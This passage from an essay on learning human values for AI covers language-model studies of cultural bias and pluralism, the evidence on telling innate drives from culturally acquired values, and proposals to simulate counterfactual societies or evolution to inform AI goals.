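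There is also no neutral way to weigh large societies against small ones. Curry and colleagues' sample counts Korea and the Copper Inuit of the Canadian Arctic once each, although Korea has tens of millions of people and the Copper Inuit are a very small group. Counting each society once suits a study of how widely values vary. A learner that weighted every person equally would give the Copper Inuit almost no weight, and one that weighted every written page equally would favour the societies that publish most.

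### Language models as records of culture

Language models learn from written text, so they inherit this last bias. They are also the closest existing systems to the one Sarma and Hay imagined, which would refine its first guess about human motives by studying books and films.

ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to learn from text how values change. They trained separate models on writing from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and designed tasks that included tracking changes in values and predicting later ones. The approach is attractive because a model trained only on today's writing would treat today's values as permanent. But the range of people who write has also changed over those centuries. If the older texts about slavery come mainly from owners and the later ones include people who had been enslaved,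 some of the apparent change in values is due to the change in who was writing.

The bias towards English was obvious in early chatbots. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation to answer as people of various ages, sexes and nationalities. They compared its answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. The model's answers accounted for 80 percent of the variation between groups in the United States, but for no significant part of the variation between groups in Japan, Vietnam or Nigeria. They report that 93 percent of the training text was in English.

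Newer models encode much more knowledge, but *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that they still default to the customs of English-speaking countries. The study tested three open models with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom in Indonesia is to put it aside and open it later. When the researchers didn't name the country, the models' advice matched local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

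So the models had learned a good deal about other cultures that they didn't use until prompted, and a false statement could easily override this knowledge. Their advice matched the documented custom in 58 to 75 percent of cases when only the country was named. When the researchers added a false statement of the custom, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately, the three models' scores fell to 18, 16 and 43 percent. In two of the models, the researchers could block the statement's influence on the answer, and the scores recovered almost fully, so the models still had the knowledge but had followed the statement instead.

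This is a serious weakness in a system meant to learn about cultures by reading, because travellers, rivals and governments have all written false things about how other people live. Further training on examples with false statements raised the scores to between 85 and 93 percent, including for countries left out of the training. The models in the study are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be misled less often. The test also has the usual limits of a study of norms, since Arif and colleagues took the customs from a website's profiles of whole countries and note that individuals within a country vary.

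Training a language model to be a useful assistant can hide some of that variation. The model first learns to predict how a text will continue, and companies then train it further to follow instructions. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current methods for this second stage make a model's answers less like the spread of answers that people give. For instance, if 60 percent of people would say yes to a question and 40 percent no, a model might say yes nearly every time. This loss isn't inevitable, because Sorensen also developed a training method that improved instruction-following while keeping more of the range.

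Even an accurate picture of a culture can be a poor guide to one of its members. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) took the World Values Survey answers of 93,000 people and tested language models on 800 of them. They gave each model 200 of a person's answers and asked it to predict others. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, was right 63.5 percent of the time, and 60.3 percent when given only demographic details. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have done better, at 65 percent. The researchers were right 74 percent of the time when they used the majority answer among the people whose known answers most resembled the person's own. The 200 answers therefore contained useful information about the person's values that GPT-4o did not use.

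## Can innate drives be told apart from culturally acquired values?

A learner could read every ethnography and find that most societies approve of helping kin and respecting property, yet still be unable to tell whether people approve of these things by nature or because they were taught to. The difference matters for prediction. A host's grandchildren will probably share his hospitality wherever they grow up if it comes from an innate drive, but they may not if he learned it from his village and they grow up in a distant city. Proposals that start from innate drives need a way to tell these cases apart, and each of the usual methods can give the wrong answer.

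### How a culture gives people new values

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) tries to explain how people acquire new ends, or terminal values. It sets aside cases where someone learns only a new means to an old end, such as when a child who loves chocolate hears that it has moved from the fridge to the cupboard.

Rigoli and Lennon start from innate incentives, which include food, water and pain as well as things that satisfy social motives and curiosity. Two processes add to these. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something the learner already wants. They describe an experiment in which researchers showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that they would no longer want it. When pressing a lever later produced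 the cue but no sugar water, the rats pressed it repeatedly. They seem to have come to want the cue for its own sake, because they should have lost interest if they had wanted it only as a way of getting sugar water.

People can learn this way by watching others. In a 1976 experiment, some children did a task, saw a visual cue and received a reward, while others only watched this happen. Both groups later did more to make the cue appear than children who had seen neither cue nor reward. Rigoli and Lennon think stories and rumours can work the same way.

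The other process is imitation. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they gave a correct answer, but at first the discs did not improve their performance. After watching other children receive discs, they did better when they could earn discs themselves. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this to mean that the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and began to want them too. This is plausible, but the children might also have guessed that they could exchange the discs for something. The rat experiment addressed that possibility by spoiling the sugar water, but the disc experiment, as Rigoli and Lennon describe it, had no such step.

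The host could have acquired his hospitality through both processes. As a boy, he may have eaten best on nights when guests came, and heard stories about a miser who died alone. He may also have watched his father get up from the table at every knock. People tend to imitate those who seem skilled, important or similar to themselves, so his father's example probably influenced him more than a passing merchant's.

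Rigoli and Lennon think reward and imitation often pull in opposite directions when a society changes. New conditions bring new rewards, which push people towards new values, while imitating the majority preserves the old ones. A taboo can therefore outlive whatever benefit it once had, and a learner shouldn't assume that a surviving custom still satisfies some drive. Their historical examples are less convincing as evidence that people's ends changed. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, peasants could bargain harder with their landlords, and some historians argue that they came to covet freedom, as their frequent revolts suggest. But peasants who had always wanted freedom would also have revolted more often once their chances of winning improved.

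### When a means becomes an end

In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport called a motive "functionally autonomous" when it no longer depends on the motives it grew out of. A man might go to sea because he needs the wages, come to love sailing, and still long for the sea after he has become a wealthy banker.

Allport's term describes the change without explaining it. Conditioned reinforcement is one possible explanation, and Rigoli and Lennon suggest why evolution might have favoured it. An animal that treats a reliable sign of food as good in itself doesn't have to work out each time how the sign leads to food. But it may keep pursuing the sign after it stops leading to food. In the laboratory, though, such cues usually lose their appeal after enough trials without food, whereas the banker may miss the sea for forty years.

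People may keep some goals longer because they build them into their idea of who they are. *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, an online discussion from 2022, includes an account of "life goals" in which someone adopts an objective because it meets a need, such as the need to belong, and then comes to identify with the objective more than with the need. The host might think of himself as a man who never turns anyone away. If so, refusing a guest would trouble him even in a country where nobody admired hospitality.

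An observer could apply the logic of the rat experiment to him by seeing whether he keeps feeding strangers in a city where it brings him neither a good reputation nor future favours. If he continues for years, he may value hospitality for its own sake, though he might also be acting out of habit. Either way, the observer wouldn't know whether the value was innate.

"Terminal" describes a value's role and "innate" describes its origin, so the two words would apply to the same values only if people could never acquire new ends. Rigoli and Lennon attribute roughly that assumption to some theories of cultural evolution, in which a hunter cares about the accuracy of his arrows only because accurate arrows bring him food. The rats' behaviour suggests that the assumption is false even for animals with much simpler lives.

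It is often hard to tell whether a person has acquired a new end. Rigoli and Lennon give the example of someone who copies a famous person's haircut. He may have come to like the haircut itself, or he may only want the prestige it brings. They admit that researchers don't yet know when people who copy prestigious people acquire new ends and when they only acquire new means to ends they already had.

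### How much do the drives determine?

If people can acquire new ends, the same drives could lead to very different values. *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* includes the argument that people with identical reward circuitry would still value different things, because different strategies would have worked for them. Two sisters might both want their parents' approval. One gets it by telling jokes and the other by doing well at school. Thirty years later, one cares about comedy and the other about scholarship.

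A stronger theory, drawing on neuroscience and machine learning, holds that most human values are concepts people learn through language. Hunger and cold strongly guide behaviour, but drives like these give someone who is warm and fed few clear signals about how to spend the day. He instead asks what he ought to do, and his culture has already taught him an answer. On this account, words such as "honour" and "freedom" come to feel good or bad partly because of the words they often appear with. If a politician mentions low taxes and patriotism together often enough, listeners who love their country may come to favour low taxes. This could explain why people's opinions on logically separate issues so often occur in the same combinations.

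Critics of this theory reply that well-fed people still have strong drives. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced as well as survived, so it probably gave people a desire for status, which food doesn't satisfy. Critics also worry that a machine that took its values mainly from what people say might pick up the ideas that spread best, which aren't necessarily good for the people who spread them.

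A defender of the theory can accept that people have a drive for status and point out that they pursue it by meeting their culture's standards. A monk may seek the respect of his monastery by owning nothing, while a banker may seek respect by owning a great deal. Both sides then agree that the drive makes people care about respect and that culture determines what earns it. They still disagree about how much the older drives influence the resulting values.

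AI researchers also disagree about whether status needs its own drive. Some think it could develop from a more general desire to affect one's surroundings, which they call empowerment. They measure this as the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens next. Suppose a child pulls a rope half the time, at random. If a bell rings whenever he pulls and never otherwise, his actions and the bell share one bit of information, because knowing whether he pulled tells you which of two equally likely outcomes occurred. If the bell rings at random, they share none. A child who likes making bells ring will presumably also like influencing other people, and status is a good way to get that influence.

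Others think status depends on specific social instincts, and point to status hierarchies in other animals. They also doubt that curiosity alone would lead a child to other people, since a curious learner could study pebbles instead. Babies would therefore need some innate tendency to attend to faces and voices. Defenders of general learning answer that babies hear so much speech that they would learn to recognise it without innate detectors, which might only speed up the learning.

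Both sides accept that altruism has some innate circuitry of its own, and at least one defender of general learning adds that it also relies heavily on a learned understanding of other minds. They disagree about how many other social instincts people have, which affects how a learner should interpret the cultural record. If every child discovers that status brings influence, every society will contain people who seek status, whether or not anyone is born with a drive for it.

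### Values found everywhere

The simplest test for an innate drive is to look for values that all cultures share, but a value can be universal without being innate. Curry and colleagues found shared values across most of the 60 societies they studied, which could be innate or learned. Every country with busy roads, for example, requires drivers to keep to one side, although no one has an innate desire to do so.

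Children everywhere also share many experiences, such as getting hurt, having to wait for things, and depending for years on older people who feed them. If conditioned reinforcement works as Rigoli and Lennon describe, these experiences could teach children to value the company of people who look after them, even without an innate drive for attachment. There is good independent evidence for such a drive, but the fact that attachment is universal adds less to it than one might expect.

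The test can also miss drives that exist. Monasteries have required celibacy for centuries, even though monks have a sex drive. Some adaptations may also appear only under particular conditions. Dearnaley suggests, for example, that people who grow up in apparent danger come to care more about cohesion. Such a drive would look like a cultural difference to anyone comparing safe societies with threatened ones.

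### What twins can show

Twin studies use differences between people instead of similarities between cultures. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, genes probably explain why identical twins are more alike. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, is:

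heritability = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Suppose researchers scored people on how much they value hospitality, and found a correlation (r) of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. The heritability would be 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, meaning that genetic differences would account for about 40 percent of the variation in that population. It wouldn't mean that genes account for 40 percent of how much any one person values hospitality.

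An innate trait can have a heritability close to zero. People grow two legs without any teaching, and most of those who have fewer lost one through injury or illness. Genetic differences therefore explain little of the variation in how many legs people have. The same would be true of a drive that everyone had to the same degree, so twin studies are worst at detecting the shared drives that would be most useful to a learner.

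A cultural trait can also be highly heritable. The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of earrings in America when only women wore them. Whether someone wore earrings depended almost entirely on their sex, and so on their chromosomes, but only because of custom. The same could happen with hospitality. If a village expected its tallest men to receive guests, those men might come to value hospitality more, and a twin study would attribute part of the difference to genes.

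### Helpers and hinderers

Babies have had little time to learn from their culture, so their preferences seem to offer more direct evidence of innate drives. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months puppet scenes in which a climber tried and failed to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed it up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, most infants reached for the helper. They also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to evaluate others by their social behaviour is innate.

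*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. The helper's scenes ended with the climber bouncing at the top of the hill, and infants may simply have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) tested the two explanations against each other in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* and found that the preference for helpers depended on the climber looking towards its goal. That fits the social explanation, because an infant who can't tell what the climber wants can't know which character is helping.

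Other researchers have struggled to find the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, showed animated versions of the scenes to infants aged 14 to 16 months, after Hamlin gave them detailed advice on the procedure. Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports a much larger replication in 37 laboratories, where about half of the infants chose the helper. It concludes that the preference in this hill scene is weaker than the original study suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

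The large replication counts heavily against the hill experiment, but not against every form of the idea. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find a preference for helpers, using a ball scene instead of a hill and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. It suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a more sensitive measure. Because the scene and the measure changed together, comparing the result with earlier studies can't show which change mattered.

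*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises the possibility that infants who see someone help are working out who cares about whom. A baby who watches a woman comfort a crying boy might conclude that she is kind, or only that she is close to the boy. In the second case, the baby has learned something useful about their relationship without approving of kindness.

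Even a reliable preference at six months wouldn't settle whether it was innate. By then, a baby has experienced thousands of helpful acts, many of which ended in milk or comfort, so the preference could have been learned through conditioned reinforcement. Learning could play an even larger part in toddlers' behaviour. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* reports that young children around the world are keen to join in with adults' chores, and argues that this early helping develops through interaction with caregivers. It cites evidence linking children's helping to encouragement and praise early in the second year. Children may start with an innate interest in joining in, which their parents then turn into a habit of helping.

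Age is also an unreliable guide in the other direction, because innate drives can appear later than learned habits. Sexual desire, for example, appears years after children have learned table manners.

### Comparison with other animals

A preference that humans share with other species is less likely to be a product of human culture. The evidence on whether other species prefer helpers is mixed. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* reports that the monkeys showed no preference after watching the hill scene. It also reviews earlier work in which chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous human to a selfish one, while cats didn't. Brown capuchins, squirrel monkeys and marmosets avoided people who made unfair exchanges. Capuchins and dogs avoided people who refused to help someone, but cats and horses showed no preference.

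A horse that prefers generous people may have learned that they are more likely to feed it. A laboratory monkey could have learned the same thing, since it has often spent years around humans who hand out food. Failures to find a preference are also hard to interpret. The macaques may not have understood the scene, or humans may have evolved an innate liking for helpers after their lineage split from that of macaques.

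The method works better for simpler drives, which makes Sarma and Hay's seven emotional systems a safer starting point than a list of moral values. But their list can't include drives that evolved only in humans, and such drives could strongly influence what people value.

### When culture changes genes

Some drives that evolved only in humans might exist because of culture. The usual example of culture affecting genes is the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Most mammals lose this ability after infancy. In some human populations many adults keep it, presumably because their ancestors kept dairy animals and people with genes for digesting lactose as adults had more surviving children. The spread of those genes then made it easier to keep living on dairy. Biologists call this process gene-culture coevolution.

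Rigoli and Lennon note that Richard Evershed and colleagues questioned the standard account in 2022. Evershed and colleagues argue that Europeans used milk for thousands of years before the gene became common, and that famine and disease may have made lactose dangerous to people who couldn't digest it. Even if they are right, the gene would have been of little use to adults in a society without milk.

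Culture could have shaped innate motives in the same way. Suppose that for several hundred generations, villages drove out people who refused to share food. People who easily felt shame, or who quickly picked up local rules, would have been more likely to stay and raise children. Their descendants might then be born with a stronger tendency to feel shame, which would be innate even though it evolved because their ancestors' culture punished selfishness.

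The possibility that culture shaped the evolution of innate drives such as shame is hard to demonstrate, since shame leaves no trace in old bones and nobody has found a gene for it comparable to the one for digesting lactose. We could also still ask what a child born today would develop without teaching. But the possibility undermines the idea that our drives finished evolving before culture began building on them. A learner that treated all innate drives as older than culture could mistake the effects of one set of human institutions for permanent parts of human nature. This risk is lower for drives that humans share with many other mammals, because those drives probably existed before human culture.

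### Why the contributions don't add up

Even with better evidence about whether a value comes from a drive or from culture, there may be no general answer to how much comes from each. Suppose the strength of someone's hospitality equals the strength of an innate drive, such as sympathy, multiplied by their culture's support for hospitality. The numbers below are invented.

| Drive | Where cultural support is 1 | Where cultural support is 3 |
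|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

Raising the drive from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the strength of the value in the first village but 3 in the second. The drive's contribution therefore depends on the culture, so a learner can't measure it in one culture and apply it to another. It also makes no sense to ask how much of the 6 came from the drive. That would be like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width, a comparison often credited to the psychologist Donald Hebb.

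If drive and support added together, the problem would disappear. The strengths would be 2 and 3 in the first village and 4 and 5 in the second, so the stronger drive would add 1 in both.

Twin studies can't solve this problem. Suppose that each village has equal numbers of people with drives of 1 and 2, and that genes explain the whole difference in drive. Within each village, everyone gets the same cultural support, so drive accounts for 100 percent of the variation. Now combine equal numbers from both villages. The four strengths are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5. People with the weaker drive average 2 and those with the stronger drive average 4, so drive now accounts for a variance of 1, or about 29 percent of the total, although nobody's drive has changed. Cultural support accounts for 64 percent, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining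 7 percent.

Under this particular rule, a learner could still isolate the drive's proportional effect. Doubling the drive doubles the strength of the value in both villages, even though the absolute increase differs. But to discover this, the learner would need a scale on which a strength of 6 is twice a strength of 3 across people and cultures. Nobody has such a scale for hospitality, and records of people's choices don't provide one.

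Other combinations of drive and culture are harder to separate. Suppose one village admires generosity and another admires thrift. In the generous village, people with a strong drive for status give away 6 meals a month and people with a weak one give 4. In the thrifty village, people with a strong drive give 1 and people with a weak one give 3. The drive increases giving in the first village and reduces it in the second, so no change of scale could make its effect constant. Both groups average 3.5 meals across the two villages, so a learner that pooled the data would conclude that the drive had no effect on giving.

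### What can still be separated

Researchers can often explain a difference between groups even when they can't separate the innate and cultural parts of one person's values. Children adopted in infancy from another country grow up speaking their adoptive parents' language, which shows that differences in language between countries are cultural, even though the capacity for language is partly innate. If children from the thrifty village grew up with families in the generous one and became as hospitable as their neighbours, that would be good evidence that culture explained the difference between the villages. The evidence would be weaker if the children had moved at age ten or if their new neighbours had treated them as outsiders.

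A learner can also record how a drive's effect changes with conditions, instead of looking for a fixed contribution. In the two villages, it might find that people who care a lot about status give more where their neighbours admire giving. That rule would help predict what would happen if the thrifty village came to admire generosity. The learner would need to observe enough different cultures to discover such rules. History supplies only a limited set, in which many influences are mixed together, and this is one reason some researchers want to simulate other cultures.

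A few drives are fairly easy to tell apart from culturally acquired values. Newborns suck before anyone could have taught them to, and people in every culture get thirsty, though their attitudes toward wine differ. There is also good evidence that fear of pain and attachment to caregivers are innate. The evidence is weaker for a drive for status and a liking of helpful people, and very weak for a specific drive behind hospitality or property. A learner could reflect this by holding its assumptions about thirst more firmly than those about property.

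No amount of evidence could show what the host would value if he had no culture. Children need company and conversation to develop normally, so a child who grew up without other people would suffer the effects of extreme neglect. His behaviour would be a poor guide to what the host, or anyone else, was born wanting.

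## What could societies that never existed tell us about human values?

History has happened only once, so nobody can check whether the host's village would still expect him to feed strangers if other people had founded it or another religion had reached it. Real societies offer too few independent comparisons to settle such questions, so some writers want to use counterfactual societies, which never existed but could have. The people in them would have human drives but a different history. Anyone who could work out what such societies would be like could compare as many as they wanted and choose how they differed.

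Nobody can yet do this for even one village. But the idea gives a fairly precise meaning to the claim that a value depends on history, and researchers have already run small social worlds in parallel to see how much they diverge.

### Counting values and collecting verdicts

Suppose a computer could rerun the history of the host's village a thousand times. The founders have the same drives in every run, but the weather differs, and so does the preacher who passes through in a bad year.

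Researchers could count how often a value appears across these histories. If villagers come to expect hospitality in 950 of them, something about human drives or village life probably leads people to it. If they do so in only 30, the real village probably came to expect it by chance. Researchers could also describe the real village to people from the other histories and ask whether it sounds like a good place to live.

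Counts of how many imagined societies adopt a practice can conflict with their members' verdicts on it. Feuds might break out in nearly every history, though most of the people involved wish they didn't. Perhaps only 30 villages ever decide to teach every child to read, but most of the others would like the idea once they heard about it. Counts are more useful for predicting what people will value, and verdicts for finding out whether one's own society has developed strange values. It is a separate question whether the verdicts of people who never lived should bind anyone.

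A count also depends on how finely the researcher describes the value. People might greet each other in all thousand histories, but bow in half of them and shake hands in the rest. Bowing would then look like an accident, and greeting like part of human nature. A value that appeared in every history could still be a learned answer to a shared problem, but a researcher could test this by changing the problem in the simulation. If hospitality vanished from every village that had an inn, a specific innate drive to feed guests would look much less likely.

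### Dearnaley's averaging method

Dearnaley, who defined human values as evolved adaptations, has also suggested a way to use verdicts. He worries that values could drift until nobody alive today would recognise them as good, but he doesn't want to freeze them as they are. His method, which he offers tentatively, works roughly like this:

1. Start from the world shortly before the arrival of AI that is more capable than people.
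2. Imagine many copies of it, and change each one at random in small, apparently insignificant ways.
3. Predict how each copy develops as they gradually drift apart.
4. Discard the copies that come to a recognisably bad end, such as extinction or people losing all control over their future.
5. Combine the values of the remaining societies, either by averaging them or by having each society rank or score all of them.
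6. Steer the real society so that it stays among those the whole group thinks best of.

For example, suppose three societies differ only in how many hours of unpaid work each person owes the community a week. Society A requires 2 hours, B requires 4 and C requires 9, and each prefers societies whose requirement is closer to its own. A first-place ranking earns 2 points and a second-place ranking earns 1.

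| Society doing the ranking | First place | Second place | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 hours) | A | B | C |
| B (4 hours) | B | A | C |
| C (9 hours) | C | B | A |

B wins with 4 points, ahead of A with 3 and C with 2. Dearnaley expects each society to rank itself first, and thinks this should average out. It does here, because each society gives itself 2 points.

Averaging the hours instead would give 5. But if C asked for 90 hours, the average would rise to 32, which A and B would both hate, while the rankings would stay the same. Averaging can also fail when nobody is extreme, as when half the societies drive on the left, half drive on the right, and the average is to drive in the middle.

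Ranking has a different weakness, which is that it can reward societies for being typical. A society that found something better would score badly unless the others could recognise the improvement. The three societies in the example couldn't, because each preferred whatever was most like itself.

### Predicting histories that drift apart

Dearnaley regards culture as chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two societies can grow until they change almost everything. While an error is still small, it grows roughly like this:

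error after t years = initial error × e^(t/T)

T is the Lyapunov time, during which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Nobody knows T for a society, but suppose it were ten years. An error of one part in a million would then make the forecast useless after about 138 years. Starting with data a thousand times more accurate would extend that by only another 69 years.

The averaging method doesn't require an exact forecast. Dearnaley compares it to predicting climate instead of weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2070, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Random errors should tend to cancel out across many simulated histories. He also thinks simulating these societies would be easier than predicting the real future, because they would have less computing power than the machine simulating them.

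Averaging many simulated histories won't remove an error that skews them all in the same direction. If the simulation makes people slightly too obedient in every history, the average society will be too obedient as well. Climate scientists can check their models for such errors against well-established physics, but nobody has comparable equations for how religions spread or why people stop believing in them.

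Discarding the societies that end in catastrophe can also change the result. Suppose that 50 of 100 histories produce free societies and 50 produce strict ones, and that 40 of the free societies and 10 of the strict ones destroy themselves. Strict societies now make up 80 percent of those left, although nobody's preferences have changed. One might accept this result because survival matters so much, but then it would be clearer to argue for strictness because it helps societies survive than to present it as what most societies prefer.

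The starting date matters too. Dearnaley's copies separate shortly before advanced AI arrives, so they all share the same world religions, world wars and abolition of slavery. Comparing them can't show whether any of these was an accident. Starting in 1700 would test more of history, but it would also treat more of what people now care about as something that could have turned out differently. *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, an Overcoming Bias blog essay, asks how anyone can separate the historical influences they embrace from those they reject as errors. A woman who opposes slavery may accept that she would have thought differently in another century and still refuse to revise her view to match the average of other centuries.

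### If every society used the method

Dearnaley sees a problem with his own proposal. If it is a good idea, most of the other societies will probably think of it too. In the example, A and C would both move towards B's 4 hours. The next time any of the three asked the others for their opinion, they would repeat its own. Galton's problem with villages that copy one another would return inside the simulation.

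Dearnaley thinks the method would still work reasonably well while the societies were moving together. Once they had met, they would be prone to groupthink. Only one history would be left, so predicting it would again be more like forecasting the weather.

His first answer is to imagine that none of the other societies uses the method. But they might then drift so far apart that some became too strange to be useful critics. He suggests a weak pull between them, just strong enough to keep their overall spread fairly constant, and admits that this needs more thought. Someone would have to choose the strength of the pull, and so decide in advance how much the critics could disagree.

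### Starting civilisation or evolution again

A more extravagant proposal, posted online, would base an AI's goal on a hypothetical civilisation. The designers would build a large facility, mark it so that a computer could recognise it, and fill it with very intelligent, sensible people and everything they would need to found a civilisation. They would later take the facility apart. They would then write a story in which the facility and its people appear on the Earth two billion years ago, and history runs until their descendants produce a marked message. The AI must pursue whatever goal the message contains.

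The plan is attractive because the descendants would have almost unlimited time to decide what to write. The proposer doesn't think it is very likely to work, and says it would need a description of physics good enough to simulate an inhabited Earth for billions of years. Even if it worked, it would rely on the verdict of a single society. A bad storm in the first winter might lead to a different message, and the plan includes no way to find this out. The founders would also bring their own culture, and whoever chose them would decide who counted as sensible.

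*Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* goes further by letting drives vary as well as culture. Its author, who gives the idea less than a 20 percent chance of being good, proposes evolving simulated creatures that could become superintelligent and would share enough of our values to be acceptable successors. The argument depends on distinguishing a list of values from the process that produced them. A small error in the list may ruin it, just as a phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger rather than someone similar to your friend. But small changes to human evolution might still have produced creatures that cared about most of the same things.

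The author thinks that simulating fewer than 100 features of human evolution might secure half the value of a future based on humanity's own CEV. These features might include the way genes shape the brain, people's ability to learn what others think by questioning them, and the pair bonds that make romantic love possible. The simulation could leave out some of evolution's burdens, such as 20-year childhoods and bodies that weigh about 50 times as much as the brain, but the author still expects it to need far too much computing power to compete with ordinary AI development.

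Readers disagreed about how much of evolution a simulation would have to repeat to produce values like ours. One thought that basic cooperation would require repeating much less of it, because cooperation might emerge whenever agents repeatedly play games in which both sides can gain. The same reader doubted that even a good simulation would reliably produce the human sense of beauty. Another thought that starting from chimpanzees might well produce fairly similar values, but that this would be hard starting from the first RNA.

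| Proposal | What stays the same | What can vary | What it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearnaley's altered histories | Human drives, and culture up to a recent date | Recent and later history | How other versions of our society would judge us |
| A new civilisation | Human biology and the founders' culture | Everything after the founding | The goal that one society would choose |
| Simulated evolution | Selected features of human evolution | Drives and culture | Which conditions produce humanlike drives |

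Simulated evolution therefore answers a different question from the other two. If the creatures were kind, that would suggest kindness doesn't depend on whatever the simulation left out. But they wouldn't be human, so we couldn't learn from them what humans value. A simulation detailed enough to be informative might contain creatures that can suffer, and carrying out Dearnaley's fourth step in that much detail could mean running histories in which everyone dies and then deleting those histories.

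### Choosing which societies count

Suppose a researcher simulates ten societies. The six farming societies endorse obeying one's elders, and the four foraging societies don't. If every society counts equally, support for obeying elders is 60 percent. If farming and foraging count equally as ways of life, support is 50 percent. If every person counts equally and each farming society has a hundred times as many people as each foraging one, farmers outnumber foragers 600 to 4 and support is 99 percent.

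These figures come from the same ten societies, so simulating them more accurately wouldn't show which figure to use. Counting by population fits the belief that people matter equally, while counting by way of life suits someone who wants to hear every distinct point of view. Counting everyone who had ever lived would bring support back down to 50 percent if each foraging society lasted 150 times as long as each farming one. The researcher would also have to decide whose opinion represents a farming society, since the elders may value obedience more than their grandchildren do.

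Anthropologists have a similar problem when they weigh Korea against the Copper Inuit, but they didn't create either society. A researcher with a simulator could raise the measured support for obeying elders simply by running more farming societies. The researcher could instead weight each society by how likely it was to arise, but that likelihood depends on when the simulation starts. A run that started in 1800 would produce few new foraging societies, while one that started 50,000 years ago would produce many.

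Perhaps the safest approach is to try several reasonable weightings and rely only on results that hold under all of them. Feeding one's children would presumably get nearly full support under every weighting, while obeying elders clearly wouldn't.

### Would the societies agree?

If people in every history ended up with the same values, the weighting wouldn't matter. They would probably agree about some things, because people with the same drives run into the same problems. Even very different purposes can lead to similar rules. For example, a society that cares above all about making paperclips and one that cares above all about making staples would probably both forbid theft, because it gets in the way of making anything, but they would still disagree about what is most worth making.

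Better information also settles some disputes. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of leaded petrol. Once it was clear enough that lead was damaging children's brains, legislators could agree to act even if they disagreed about how far governments should control business. Yudkowsky and Soares expect knowledge to settle only some disputes this way, and only within some cultures.

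Some defenders of CEV expect more agreement than that. They think a correct extrapolation is based on human nature, so it should reach the same answer whether it begins with a saint or a sinner, in a humane society or a dystopia. Counterfactual societies could test this. If people from ancient Rome and people from a world without Rome kept reaching different conclusions however long they reflected, the answer would depend on the starting point.

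Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness owes a lot to accidents of biology and culture. On the biology, they guess that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as models, and so came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling. That would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. An alien species might instead have evolved to calculate who its relatives were, and never come to care about anyone else. That possibility is a problem for simulated evolution, but people in a counterfactual human society would still wince, because they would have human drives.

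The cultural part of their argument applies more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares believe slavery mostly ended in part because Christians held that God made all people and gave them equal standing. This belief may also have helped Christianity spread, since it gave believers a reason to convert distant peoples. They don't think the history supports the idea that humanity would have turned against slavery whichever path its culture took, though they would like to believe it.

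The history is hard to interpret, though. Christians also defended slavery for many centuries, so the belief clearly wasn't enough by itself. In China, Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone in the fifth century BC, so similar ideas can arise without Christianity, although his didn't end slavery there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is surely more than one route to caring about everyone, but they are less sure how often a society would find one.

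*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives three possible explanations for the recent spread of liberal values. The spread could be a single wave, and other values might easily have spread instead if, for example, China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Modern economies might favour liberal values. Or trade and the fear of war might give countries an incentive to think alike.

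Our history fits all three explanations, but other histories could help us tell them apart. If modern economies favour liberal values, most societies that industrialise should become liberal. If trade and the fear of war push countries to conform, countries within each history should come to share the same values, though perhaps liberal ones in one history and authoritarian ones in another. If liberal values spread by luck, small changes early on should often have led to different values spreading instead.

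Forethought also points out that people may change their views because disagreeing would harm them. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Societies in separate histories couldn't pressure one another, so if they agreed, this would be better evidence of a shared human tendency than agreement between countries that trade and fight.

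### How strongly shared drives pull people together

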